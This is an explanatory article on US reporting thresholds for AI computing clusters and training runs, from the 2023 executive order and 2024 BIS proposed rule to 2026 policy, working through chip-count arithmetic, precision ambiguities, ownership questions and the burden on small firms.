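# Reporting Thresholds for AI Computing Clusters and the Burden of Technical Disclosure on Small Firms

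## Why governments ask firms to report computing clusters

A computing cluster is a large number of AI chips connected by a fast network so they can work on the same job. Developers use clusters to train AI models and later to run the finished models for customers. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it performs well. In October 2023 the US government set out to require firms to report when they acquired a cluster above a certain size or planned to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. It completed only one mandatory survey and proposed one rule, and the rule never took effect. State laws and bills in Congress have since included their own thresholds.

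### Speed and total

Both kinds of limit are expressed in operations. An operation (often written FLOP, for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step by a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster's size is the number of operations it could perform each second, while the computation behind a model is the total number of operations used to train it, however long the training took.

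The US order of 2023 and the proposed rule of 2024 set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second and the training threshold at 10^26 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. This assumes the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, which is the chip maker's stated peak speed multiplied by the number of chips. Real training is slower, and at a third of the peak the same job would take about five weeks.

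The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* compared the training threshold with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The largest version of GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, around 1/318 of the threshold. A cluster at the reporting threshold for clusters could in theory repeat that training in under an hour. The firm also estimated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That estimate used a peak chip speed that relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in calculations. The 2024 proposal excluded sparsity, which roughly doubles the number of chips needed.

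A regulator would want both figures because the cluster shows who could build a powerful model, while the training total shows who has built one or is about to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the proposed rule, gave roughly this reason in the Federal Register (2024), saying it wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware for it.

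A cluster also has to exist before anyone can train a model on it, and it has a physical location. The firm that owns the chips is often not the firm that trains the model, because cloud companies rent out their clusters. A government that heard only from developers would depend on each of them to come forward. With a list of large clusters, it would at least know which firms' customers to ask about.

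A list of clusters is a poor guide to which models are being trained, though. The chips may be serving customers or training many small models rather than a large one. A developer can also train a large model without having to report the cluster. A cluster a tenth as fast as the reporting threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days at its theoretical maximum. Neither threshold can therefore replace the other. This matters particularly for start-ups, because one that rents all its computing may possess no cluster and still cross the training threshold.

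### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Executive orders mostly instruct officials, but this one also led to duties for private parties, which is why Morrison Foerster singled it out.

In his executive order on AI, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting requirements. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, would have to give the government information about the models on an ongoing basis. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to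 be, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

Commerce was supposed to set the technical thresholds and keep them up to date. Until it did, the figures in the order applied. Morrison Foerster cited a press report in which an administration official said that the training threshold was just high enough to exclude the models that existed then, and that the next generation would probably cross it.

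A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to make private firms hand over information. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War broke out. The Act gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to obtain information, require reports and inspect records. The president can use this power, among other things, to study whether US industry can support the national defence. Earlier orders had delegated it to the Commerce Department and then to BIS, which has long used it to survey defence suppliers.

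It was uncertain whether the Defense Production Act extended to AI developers. The president may use the Act's powers only for national defence, which the Act defines as military and energy production, critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". The law firm Morrison Foerster asked whether the compelled disclosures fell within that definition but did not answer the question.

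When BIS published the proposed rule, it argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals, so the government has to know which US firms can supply those models. It said the government also needs to know how developers test for safety, because an unreliable model could get people killed in military use, and how well they protect their models, because it cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate. Lastly, hostile states or groups might use these models to develop weapons, so the government should learn what dangerous abilities developers have found by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm.

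The first part is an ordinary industrial survey, of the kind BIS had run for years. The last part is harder to justify as one because it covers what strangers might do with an industry's products, not just what the industry can supply. A firm challenging the rule in court would probably have started there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing frontier AI models or planning to. It later described the survey as a pilot in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS issued the release with the proposed rule on 9 September 2024. The Federal Register published the rule two days later, and the public had until 11 October to comment.

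The proposal would have replaced a one-off survey with a duty to notify BIS every quarter, looking six months ahead. BIS chose which companies to survey, but under the rule each firm would have had to work out for itself whether it was over a threshold. This would have placed a small burden even on firms that turned out to be under it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order had contained both the instruction to collect the reports and the thresholds that triggered them. BIS had proposed its reporting rule four months before the revocation and never made it final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as neither enacted nor finalised two months before the revocation, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for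 the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). No federal rule now requires a firm to report a cluster in the United States because of its size.

### Federal policy since June 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration returned to overseeing powerful models, with a different approach. In April the developer Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had striking cybersecurity abilities, including hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

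This order has no compute threshold. It calls for classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm WilmerHale stressed in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers who take part keep control over when they release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out the obvious weakness that major developers could decline to take part.

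Even a small firm can estimate its training total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. It cannot calculate the result of a classified test this way, and another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned that developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify. In principle, a start-up with a cheap model that is very capable at hacking could qualify, while a company that used 10^26 operations to train a model without that ability would not. The scheme does not cover cluster owners unless they also develop models.

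Little is public about how the scheme works. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met the 1 August deadline for designing the framework, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers among the questions nobody outside could answer.

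There is also a dispute over how voluntary it is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued in August that it is voluntary in name only. Its evidence is mostly a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

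The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, and Conner also wrote its article, so the two pieces are not independent sources. But the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Soon after the June signing, Ropes & Gray had warned that voluntary schemes tend to become less optional once most of an industry joins. On this evidence, "voluntary" seems to overstate how much choice the leading developers have, though none of the cases involves a start-up.

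Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Recent federal documents therefore refer to AI as "SI". That autumn, six large AI firms signed a separate accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is voluntary too, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

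Then, on 19 November, a new BIS export rule took effect that does depend on the amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres abroad that rent computing to companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre if they know that it will provide those customers with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds linked data centres together, so operators cannot get under the limit by splitting the chips between sites that work as a unified whole. BIS, which wrote the 2024 proposal, therefore still attaches duties to computing power, but this rule controls foreign access to chips and does not give the government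 a list of domestic clusters.

### The claim about start-ups

The 2024 Commerce Department proposal remains the most detailed American plan for requiring firms to report computing clusters, and anyone reviving the idea would probably start from it. One objection to such a requirement is that it would apply to start-ups that cannot afford to comply.

The burden on small firms depends on three things: which firms must report, what they must disclose, and what disclosure costs them. If the thresholds are far above the computing power any small firm owns or rents, a small firm's only expense is checking that it is exempt, however long the report is. If some small firms do cross the thresholds, their burden depends largely on whether BIS requires an email with an address and a number, or an account of the firm's security and test results that takes engineers and lawyers weeks to write. Much of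 that work would be a fixed cost, about the same for a company of thirty people as for one of thirty thousand.

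## How to work out whether a cluster crosses the threshold

A firm with many AI chips would first have had to work out whether they formed a reportable cluster. BIS defined one in the Federal Register as a set of machines "transitively connected" by data centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". BIS added in a note that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

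Machines are transitively connected if a chain of links joins them. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. Operators usually put their AI servers on a shared network, so the cluster will often be everything in the building, no matter how many customers share it or what jobs they run.

Sparsity, the shortcut that skips zeros, works on groups of four numbers in Nvidia's chips. If two of the four are zero, the chip skips them and finishes in half the time, which lets Nvidia advertise double the speed. A model only benefits if half its weights are zero in that pattern, and in ordinary training they are not. BIS therefore wanted the speed without sparsity, which is easy to find because Nvidia states in a footnote to its H100 data sheet that the speeds shown are with sparsity and are half as high without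 it.

The basic step of AI training is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. BIS counted this as two operations because that is the industry convention, although a chip does both in one go and somebody could reasonably count them as one. Data sheet speeds already follow the convention, so a firm can use them without adjustment. Doubling them would give twice the right answer.

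### What BIS changed from the executive order

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) used the same 10^20 figure but defined a cluster differently. The machines had to be in a single data centre, and the network only had to be faster than 100 Gbit/s. The order did not mention sparsity.

Raising the network speed to 300 Gbit/s probably excludes very few clusters. Nvidia's performance comparisons pair its 2020 chip, the A100, with HDR networking, which carries 200 Gbit/s per link, and the later H100 with NDR, which carries 400. The new limit falls between the two, but a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The limit excludes no clusters built from current chips on their standard networks. Nvidia lists enough networking on a board of eight B200s, a newer chip, to give each one at least 400 Gbit/s.

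BIS also did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applies to each link or to each machine. A server with eight A100s, each on its own 200 Gbit/s link, has 1,600 Gbit/s in total. If the figure applies to each machine, the change excludes even fewer clusters.

The words "without sparsity" narrow coverage much more. Under the order, a firm could not be sure it was allowed to use the lower speed.

Dropping the single-site wording may widen coverage. For example, a firm might have two data centres, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second. Neither was large enough to report under the order, but under the 2024 proposal they could form one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 if a fast enough link joined them. The firm could argue that a long-distance cable between two sites is not "data center networking", and the proposal does not settle whether it is. The BIS export rule on foreign data centres is clearer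 because it counts linked sites together.

It is now normal to build a cluster across linked sites. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) announced in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its own AI chips (TPUs) in one data centre, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. Google's limits with Nvidia's newest chips are 80,000 at one site and 960,000 across several. Nvidia also sells equipment for joining data centres.

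The wording hardly matters for Google, because a site with 134,000 of those chips is far over the threshold by itself. It would affect firms with several medium-sized sites, none of which would qualify alone. If the change brought in any new firms, they would have been smaller than the companies BIS had in mind.

### Chips times speed

A firm can check whether its cluster crosses the threshold by multiplying the number of chips by the maker's stated peak speed for one chip and comparing the result with 10^20. Dividing 10^20 by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

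A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. With fewer bits, each operation takes less work, so the chip can do more operations per second. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops (1 teraflop is 10^12 operations per second) at 16-bit precision with sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is 989.5 teraflops, so a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second (10^20 divided by 9.895 × 10^14). At 8-bit precision, the speed doubles and the number of chips falls to about 50,500.

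Morrison Foerster's estimate of 50,000 matches this second figure only by coincidence, because sparsity and halving the number of bits both double the 16-bit speed.

The table repeats the calculation for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are its previous generation, and it now lists their successor, Rubin, as available. Google announced the TPU 8t in April 2026, and AMD launched its MI455X on 23 July 2026. Each cell gives the number of chips needed to reach 10^20, followed by the speed of one chip in petaflops (10^15 operations per second) without sparsity.

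| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 (0.99) | 50,500 (1.98) | no 4-bit speed listed |
| Nvidia B200 | 44,400 (2.25) | 22,200 (4.5) | 11,100 (9) |
| Nvidia B300 | 44,400 (2.25) | 22,200 (4.5) | 7,400 (13.5) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 (4) | 5,700 (17.5) | 2,900 (35) |
| AMD MI455X | 20,000 (5) | 5,000 (20.1) | 2,500 (40.3) |
| Google TPU 8t | no speed listed | 15,900 (6.3) | 7,900 (12.6) |

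*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only the 4-bit speed for the TPU 8t. It reports that 4-bit numbers double the chip's throughput, so the 8-bit entry is half the 4-bit one.

The table also shows that a cluster of fewer than about 2,480 chips is below the threshold, whichever of the listed chips it uses and whichever precision counts. A small firm with 2,000 of these chips therefore doesn't need to calculate any further.

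It is easy to copy the wrong speed from a chip's data sheet, because some figures include sparsity and others don't. Nvidia's main figures for the H100 include it. For the B200, Nvidia gives 4-bit speeds both with and without sparsity, but 8-bit and 16-bit speeds only with it. For Rubin, the 4-bit training speed excludes sparsity, while the 4-bit speed for running finished models includes it. AMD lists its figures with sparsity on separate lines. The manufacturers document these choices, but anyone adding up a cluster's speed from several data sheets could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

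An article on the legal website JD Supra, written soon after the executive order, shows how this happens. It estimated that a firm would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, which hold eight H100s each, to reach the threshold, but it had rounded the server's rated speed of 32 petaflops down to 10^16 operations per second. Without the rounding, the answer is 3,125 servers. But 32 petaflops is the 8-bit speed with sparsity, so on the terms of the 2024 proposal the answer is about 6,300 servers at 8-bit precision or 12,600 at 16-bit, and the estimate of 10,000 is wrong on every reading.

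### Which precision counts

BIS did not specify a precision, and some clusters cross the threshold at one precision but not at another. Suppose a firm has 24,000 B200s on one network. At 16-bit precision, their theoretical maximum is 5.4 × 10^19 operations per second, little more than half the threshold. At 8-bit it is 1.08 × 10^20, which is 8% over, and at 4-bit it is more than double the threshold.

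The term "theoretical maximum" suggests using the highest speed on the data sheet, even if that is four times the 16-bit figure. The firm's best reply is that the maximum has to be "for AI training", so a speed that developers use only to run finished models should not count.

That reply might justify excluding the B200's 4-bit speed, which Nvidia does not describe as a training speed. It is much weaker for the 8-bit speed, because Nvidia was already promoting 8-bit precision as a way to train models faster on the H100. So the 24,000 chips probably form a reportable cluster, and a cautious lawyer would tell the firm to notify BIS. The reply fails for Rubin, because Nvidia labels its 4-bit figure of 35 petaflops as a training speed.

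The problem also gets worse with each generation of chips. The highest listed speed is twice the 16-bit speed for an H100, four times for a B200, and nearly nine times for Rubin. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, and a firm would reach the threshold with 348 racks if speed is counted at 16-bit precision, but with only 40 if it is counted at 4-bit.

The same gap appears in electricity use. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 160, 700 or 1,400 exaflops (10^18 operations per second), depending on precision. All three figures are above the threshold of 100 exaflops. If computing power scales in proportion to electricity use, a smaller site would reach the threshold at about 62 megawatts using the 16-bit figure, but at about 7 megawatts using the 4-bit one. A 62-megawatt data centre is very large, whereas plenty of ordinary commercial ones draw 7 megawatts.

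Google builds the TPU 8t into units of 9,600 chips. Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave the speed of one unit as 121 exaflops without stating a precision, but the figure matches the 4-bit speed. One unit is therefore over the threshold at 4-bit precision but well under it at 8-bit, where its speed is about 60 exaflops.

BIS could have partly solved this problem with the measure it used in its October 2023 export controls on AI chips, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. For a B200, this gives the same result at all three precisions, since 2.25 × 16, 4.5 × 8 and 9 × 4 all equal 36. A reporting threshold in those units would give the firm with 24,000 B200s a single answer. It would work less well for Rubin, where the 8-bit and 4-bit results are still a little more than twice the 16-bit one, though this is much smaller than the ninefold gap in raw speed.

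### Unfinished and mixed clusters

A firm usually fills a data centre over several months, and the 2024 proposal covered plans as well as finished clusters. In a notification due on 15 April, a firm would have had to include everything it planned to do by 15 October.

Suppose a firm is installing 30,000 Rubin chips in three equal batches. Using the 16-bit speed, its cluster would cross the threshold at 25,000 chips, when the third batch is installed. If the firm expected that batch by 15 October, it would have to notify BIS in April, perhaps before any chips had arrived. If the delivery then slipped, BIS would have a report of a cluster that did not exist. With the 4-bit speed, the first batch alone would be more than three times the threshold.

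BIS did not specify when a chip starts to count toward the threshold. The word "connected" suggests that chips still in boxes do not count, but it is less clear whether racks that are on the network and waiting for power do. Chip speeds may also change, because Nvidia marks its Rubin figures for eight-chip boards as preliminary. These uncertainties only matter to a firm close to the threshold.

The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the reporting duty in the proposed rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. This left it unclear whether a firm had to keep reporting a cluster that was simply in continuous use. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, asked BIS about this (SIIA, 2024), but BIS never issued a final rule.

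Many clusters contain more than one kind of chip, and the natural method is to add up the totals for each kind. A firm with 40,000 H100s and 15,000 B200s on one network has 7.3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is under the threshold, and 1.47 × 10^20 at 8-bit, which is over. The method does not work at 4-bit because the H100 has no 4-bit speed. The firm could leave out its H100s and report 1.35 × 10^20, or take each chip at its own fastest speed and report 2.14 × 10^20. Both totals are over the threshold, so the firm would have to notify BIS, but BIS could not safely compare its figure with another firm's.

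### How long a cluster takes to reach the training threshold

In real training, chips run below their peak speed because they are sometimes idle until data or results from other chips arrive. If a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second runs at 40% of that peak, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations each second and reaches the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth the size, running at the same percentage of its peak, needs about 290 days.

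A developer needs a cluster with a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second to perform 10^26 operations in six months at 40% of that peak. That speed is less than a sixth of the cluster threshold. Roughly 7,000 B200s training at 16-bit precision would reach it.

These times assume that the developer trains at the same precision the firm used to measure the cluster. If the 4-bit speed counts, a cluster of 2,857 Rubins is exactly at the threshold. A developer who trains on it at 16-bit precision, again at 40% of peak, needs about 250 days to reach 10^26 operations. Counting the 4-bit speed would therefore bring in clusters that are of little use for training a very large model at 16-bit precision.

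The order also set a lower training threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This is a thousandth of the general threshold, so a cluster a thousandth the size can reach it in the same time. About 100 H100s, which a biotechnology start-up could easily afford, would reach it in 29 days at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. BIS left these models out of the proposed rule and planned to deal with them in a separate survey.

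### Counting the operations used in training

Precision causes less trouble for the training threshold, because a developer counts the operations used in training, and that number is about the same whether each one used 16 bits or 8. It is harder to decide which operations count toward a model's total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard. It noted that published estimates usually leave out test runs and later fine-tuning, and cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

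BIS defined training more broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named fine-tuning as an example. It did not explain whether a long pre-training run and the fine-tuning that follows count as one training run or two.

The EU's AI Act is broader still, counting all the computation used to improve a model before release, including the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by other models). For example, a model might take 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Pre-training and fine-tuning together come to 9 × 10^25, which is under the American threshold of 10^26. Including the synthetic data, as the European method does, brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

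According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of total compute when the EU drafted its Act, so the later stages could rarely change whether the total crossed the threshold. Developers now use much more compute to generate synthetic data and to train models to reason after pre-training, and regulators' methods often leave this compute out.

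The most detailed proposal for a common method comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on the subject recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer can then choose between two methods.

The more precise method is to calculate the total number of training operations from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running a token through the model takes one multiply-accumulate per parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations, very close to the published figure.

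The Forum leaves out some operations that chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a developer recalculates everything, the six operations become eight, a third more. The Forum argues that this repeated work should not count because it does not improve the model. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations by the Forum's method is therefore under the threshold, but it would be slightly over if the developer recalculated everything and those operations counted.

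The Forum would also exclude versions of a model that the developer abandoned, and would accept any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, all of their computation counts towards one model. A chatbot with a separately trained safety filter counts as two models. Where several variants of one model exceed the threshold, the developer would report only the best of them every six months.

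SIIA asked BIS to copy these principles so that firms would report comparable numbers. The request was reasonable, and a small firm would gain most from a ready-made method because it is least likely to have staff who could devise one. But the Forum's members would be the first to report under any such rule, and most of the exclusions lower their totals or reduce the number of models they report. If BIS had adopted the whole list, it would have known less about how much computation the largest developers were using. The equal treatment of precisions and the 5% tolerance seem harmless. The exclusion of abandoned versions is more doubtful, since a developer learns from its failures and decides for itself which versions count as failures.

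The Forum's other method multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed. This overstates the total because no chip runs at its peak for weeks. If the firm with 24,000 B200s trains for 30 days at 16-bit precision, the method gives 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. If the chips average 40% of peak, the true total is 5.6 × 10^25. The firm would have to do the more precise calculation to show that it was exempt.

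For most start-ups the rough method is enough. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days gets 1.5 × 10^25 operations even at the full 8-bit speed, which is less than a sixth of the training threshold. To calculate this, it needs only its cloud provider's invoice and the chip's data sheet.

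## Which firms would have to report, and how many more could follow

A company that rents chips to a start-up may have to report even when the start-up is well below the training threshold, because the cluster threshold depends on the machines, not how they are used. A cloud company with 50,000 B200s on one network would have exceeded the 2024 proposal's cluster threshold at every numerical precision, even if it never trained a model and its customers only used the chips to run chatbots.

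In the Federal Register, BIS placed the reporting duty on "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. It made no exemption for small size or non-profit status, and noted that its definition of a company may include universities and research centres.

### Owner, tenant and landlord

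A covered person would have had to notify BIS on "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large enough cluster. BIS did not define any of these terms. This matters because often one firm buys the chips, another houses them and a third uses them.

One example is a former cryptocurrency mine in Marble, North Carolina. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC*, Core Scientific converted the building and handed its full capacity to CoreWeave, a cloud company, by May 2026. CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI may be the customer using them. Epoch estimates the cluster at 79,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the same combined 8-bit speed as 79,000 H100s. The threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents, so at least one of the three firms would have to report.

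CoreWeave would clearly have to report the cluster, because it acquired the chips. Its tenant, OpenAI, probably would not, because a customer who logs in over the internet uses a cluster without possessing it in the ordinary sense. OpenAI would still have to report to BIS if it trained a large enough model.

The answer is less clear when a tenant takes a whole cluster. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists large clusters and their sources up to October 2026, includes Anthropic's lease of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, nearly every chip on the site. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI and now part of SpaceX, owns the cluster. If Anthropic decides what runs on the chips and nobody else can use them, "coming into possession" fairly describes the lease.

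The landlord, Core Scientific, has physical custody of the machines in Marble and supplies their power and cooling. A lawyer could argue that this is possession, or that converting the mine to hold AI chips was "developing" a cluster. BIS probably intended neither reading, since a landlord may not know what its tenant has installed. But BIS defined "knowledge" in the proposal and never used it in the duties, so a landlord could not be sure that ignorance would excuse it.

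The largest clusters are commonly owned by one company and used by another. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is the builder and landlord, while Oracle owns the chips and leases them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that Epoch estimates ownership and use separately because they differ so often.

If all three firms notified BIS, it might count the same cluster three times, and if each assumed that another would report, BIS would receive no reports. BIS could have avoided both problems by placing the duty to report on whoever owns the chips.

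### Plans and foreign companies

The duty also applied to anyone who planned to acquire a cluster within six months, but BIS did not explain how firm a plan had to be. The ambiguity matters most to chip-rental start-ups, which often announce a cluster before they have the money or the chips. A founder looking for investors to pay for 30,000 B200s by the summer has a plan in the everyday sense, whereas a large company would probably not say it had a plan until its board had approved the purchase or it had signed an order.

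Many such plans change. The State of AI Report sorts clusters into deployed, installing and announced. In October 2026 it removed a reported 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia because the operator's later figures could not have included it. Under the 2024 proposal, an American start-up in that position might have had to notify BIS and answer the agency's questions about a cluster it never built.

The definition of a covered person also leaves a gap for foreign owners. It covers individuals in the United States, but only entities organized under US law. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, lists a cluster of about 72,000 H100-equivalents in Barker, New York, that belongs to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. If Core42 holds those chips through an American subsidiary, that subsidiary has to report, but an Emirati company holding them directly doesn't seem to be covered,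 which is odd for a rule about national security.

An American company would have to report a cluster in Norway that it owned directly or through a branch, because BIS did not limit the requirement to clusters in the United States. A subsidiary organized under Norwegian law would fall outside the definition, but BIS could still argue that the parent had acquired the cluster.

### BIS's count of zero to 15

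BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in September 2024, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the number to grow, but added that Commerce would update the thresholds, which might limit how many more firms had to report.

This estimate had a legal purpose under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires an agency to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, small non-profits and small local governments. The agency can skip the analysis by certifying that the rule will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of them. Commerce's chief counsel for regulation made that certification, so BIS did not have to work out what reporting would cost a small firm.

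BIS did not explain where the range came from. It cited only Epoch's tracking of large models, which supports the claim that almost no existing model had reached 10^26 operations but does not count clusters.

Whether the lower end of the range was defensible depends on which numerical precision BIS meant. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 history of the largest AI data centres, Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, nine days before the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. That is about 1% below the threshold at 16-bit precision but nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit. A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, was also over the threshold at 8-bit. The number of companies over the threshold may therefore have been zero at 16-bit precision and at least two at 8-bit.

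### How many firms hold such clusters now

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, their term for large clusters on one campus. They found that the speed of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed about equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Companies owned about 80% of the total computing power by 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and about three-quarters of it was in the United States.

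Growth has since outpaced that trend. In March 2025, Colossus 1 was the largest cluster in the dataset, with 200,000 chips and twice the threshold speed at 16-bit precision. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest site. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or 29 times the threshold at 8-bit precision.

Eight companies in Epoch's June table own at least one American site over the threshold at 8-bit precision: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Globaia's September copy of the data adds Nebius, a Dutch cloud company with about 57,000 H100-equivalents in New Jersey. It also lists Core42 separately, with 72,000 that the June table had included in Fluidstack's site. Fluidstack should be over the threshold even without them, because Epoch projected that the whole site would reach 270,000 by the end of October. The State of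 AI Report adds Tesla, with about 66,000. That makes eleven owners, which is within the range BIS gave two years earlier. At 16-bit precision, only the eight in the June table are over the threshold.

Eleven is probably an undercount. Epoch AI's site data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, so the ones it misses are likely to be smaller. A cluster just over the threshold is now small by Epoch's standards, so any smaller firms above the threshold would be among the hardest to find. The count also has an error in the other direction, because Epoch treats nearby buildings as one site whether or not a network joins them.

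BIS's interpretation of "possession" would affect the count more than either error. Counting tenants would add OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to thirteen firms. Also counting landlords would add Core Scientific, Applied Digital, Crusoe and TeraWulf, bringing the total to seventeen, which is above BIS's range even with no new clusters.

Many well-known holders of AI chips are still below the threshold. The table shows what percentage of the threshold each holder would reach if all the chips the State of AI Report lists for it were on one network.

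| Holder | Chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (carmaker) | about 66,000 H100-equivalents | 65% | 131% | no 4-bit speed |
| CoreWeave, one cluster (cloud) | 42,000 H200 | 42% | 83% | no 4-bit speed |
| Voltage Park (chip rental) | 24,000 H100 | 24% | 47% | no 4-bit speed |
| Lambda (chip rental) | 10,000 GB300 | 23% | 45% | 135% |
| Jane Street (trading firm) | 4,032 GB300 | 9% | 18% | 54% |
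| Eli Lilly (drug company) | 1,016 B300 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| University of Illinois, DeltaAI | 608 GH200 | 0.6% | 1.2% | no 4-bit speed |

The calculation treats an H200 or GH200 as equal in speed to an H100, and a GB300 as equal to a B300. Lambda, which started as a small company, now rents out a cluster that is less than half the threshold at 8-bit precision but over it at 4-bit. Because BIS never specified a precision, Lambda would need a lawyer to determine whether it had to report.

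The State of AI Report shows most start-ups that train models renting chips from other companies. Cohere and Runway rent from CoreWeave, for example, and Thinking Machines rents from Google. Sarvam, an Indian start-up, rents 4,096 H100s, about 8% of the threshold at 8-bit precision. Even if BIS treated tenants as possessing the chips they rent, these firms would have to report a cluster only if they rented far more chips.

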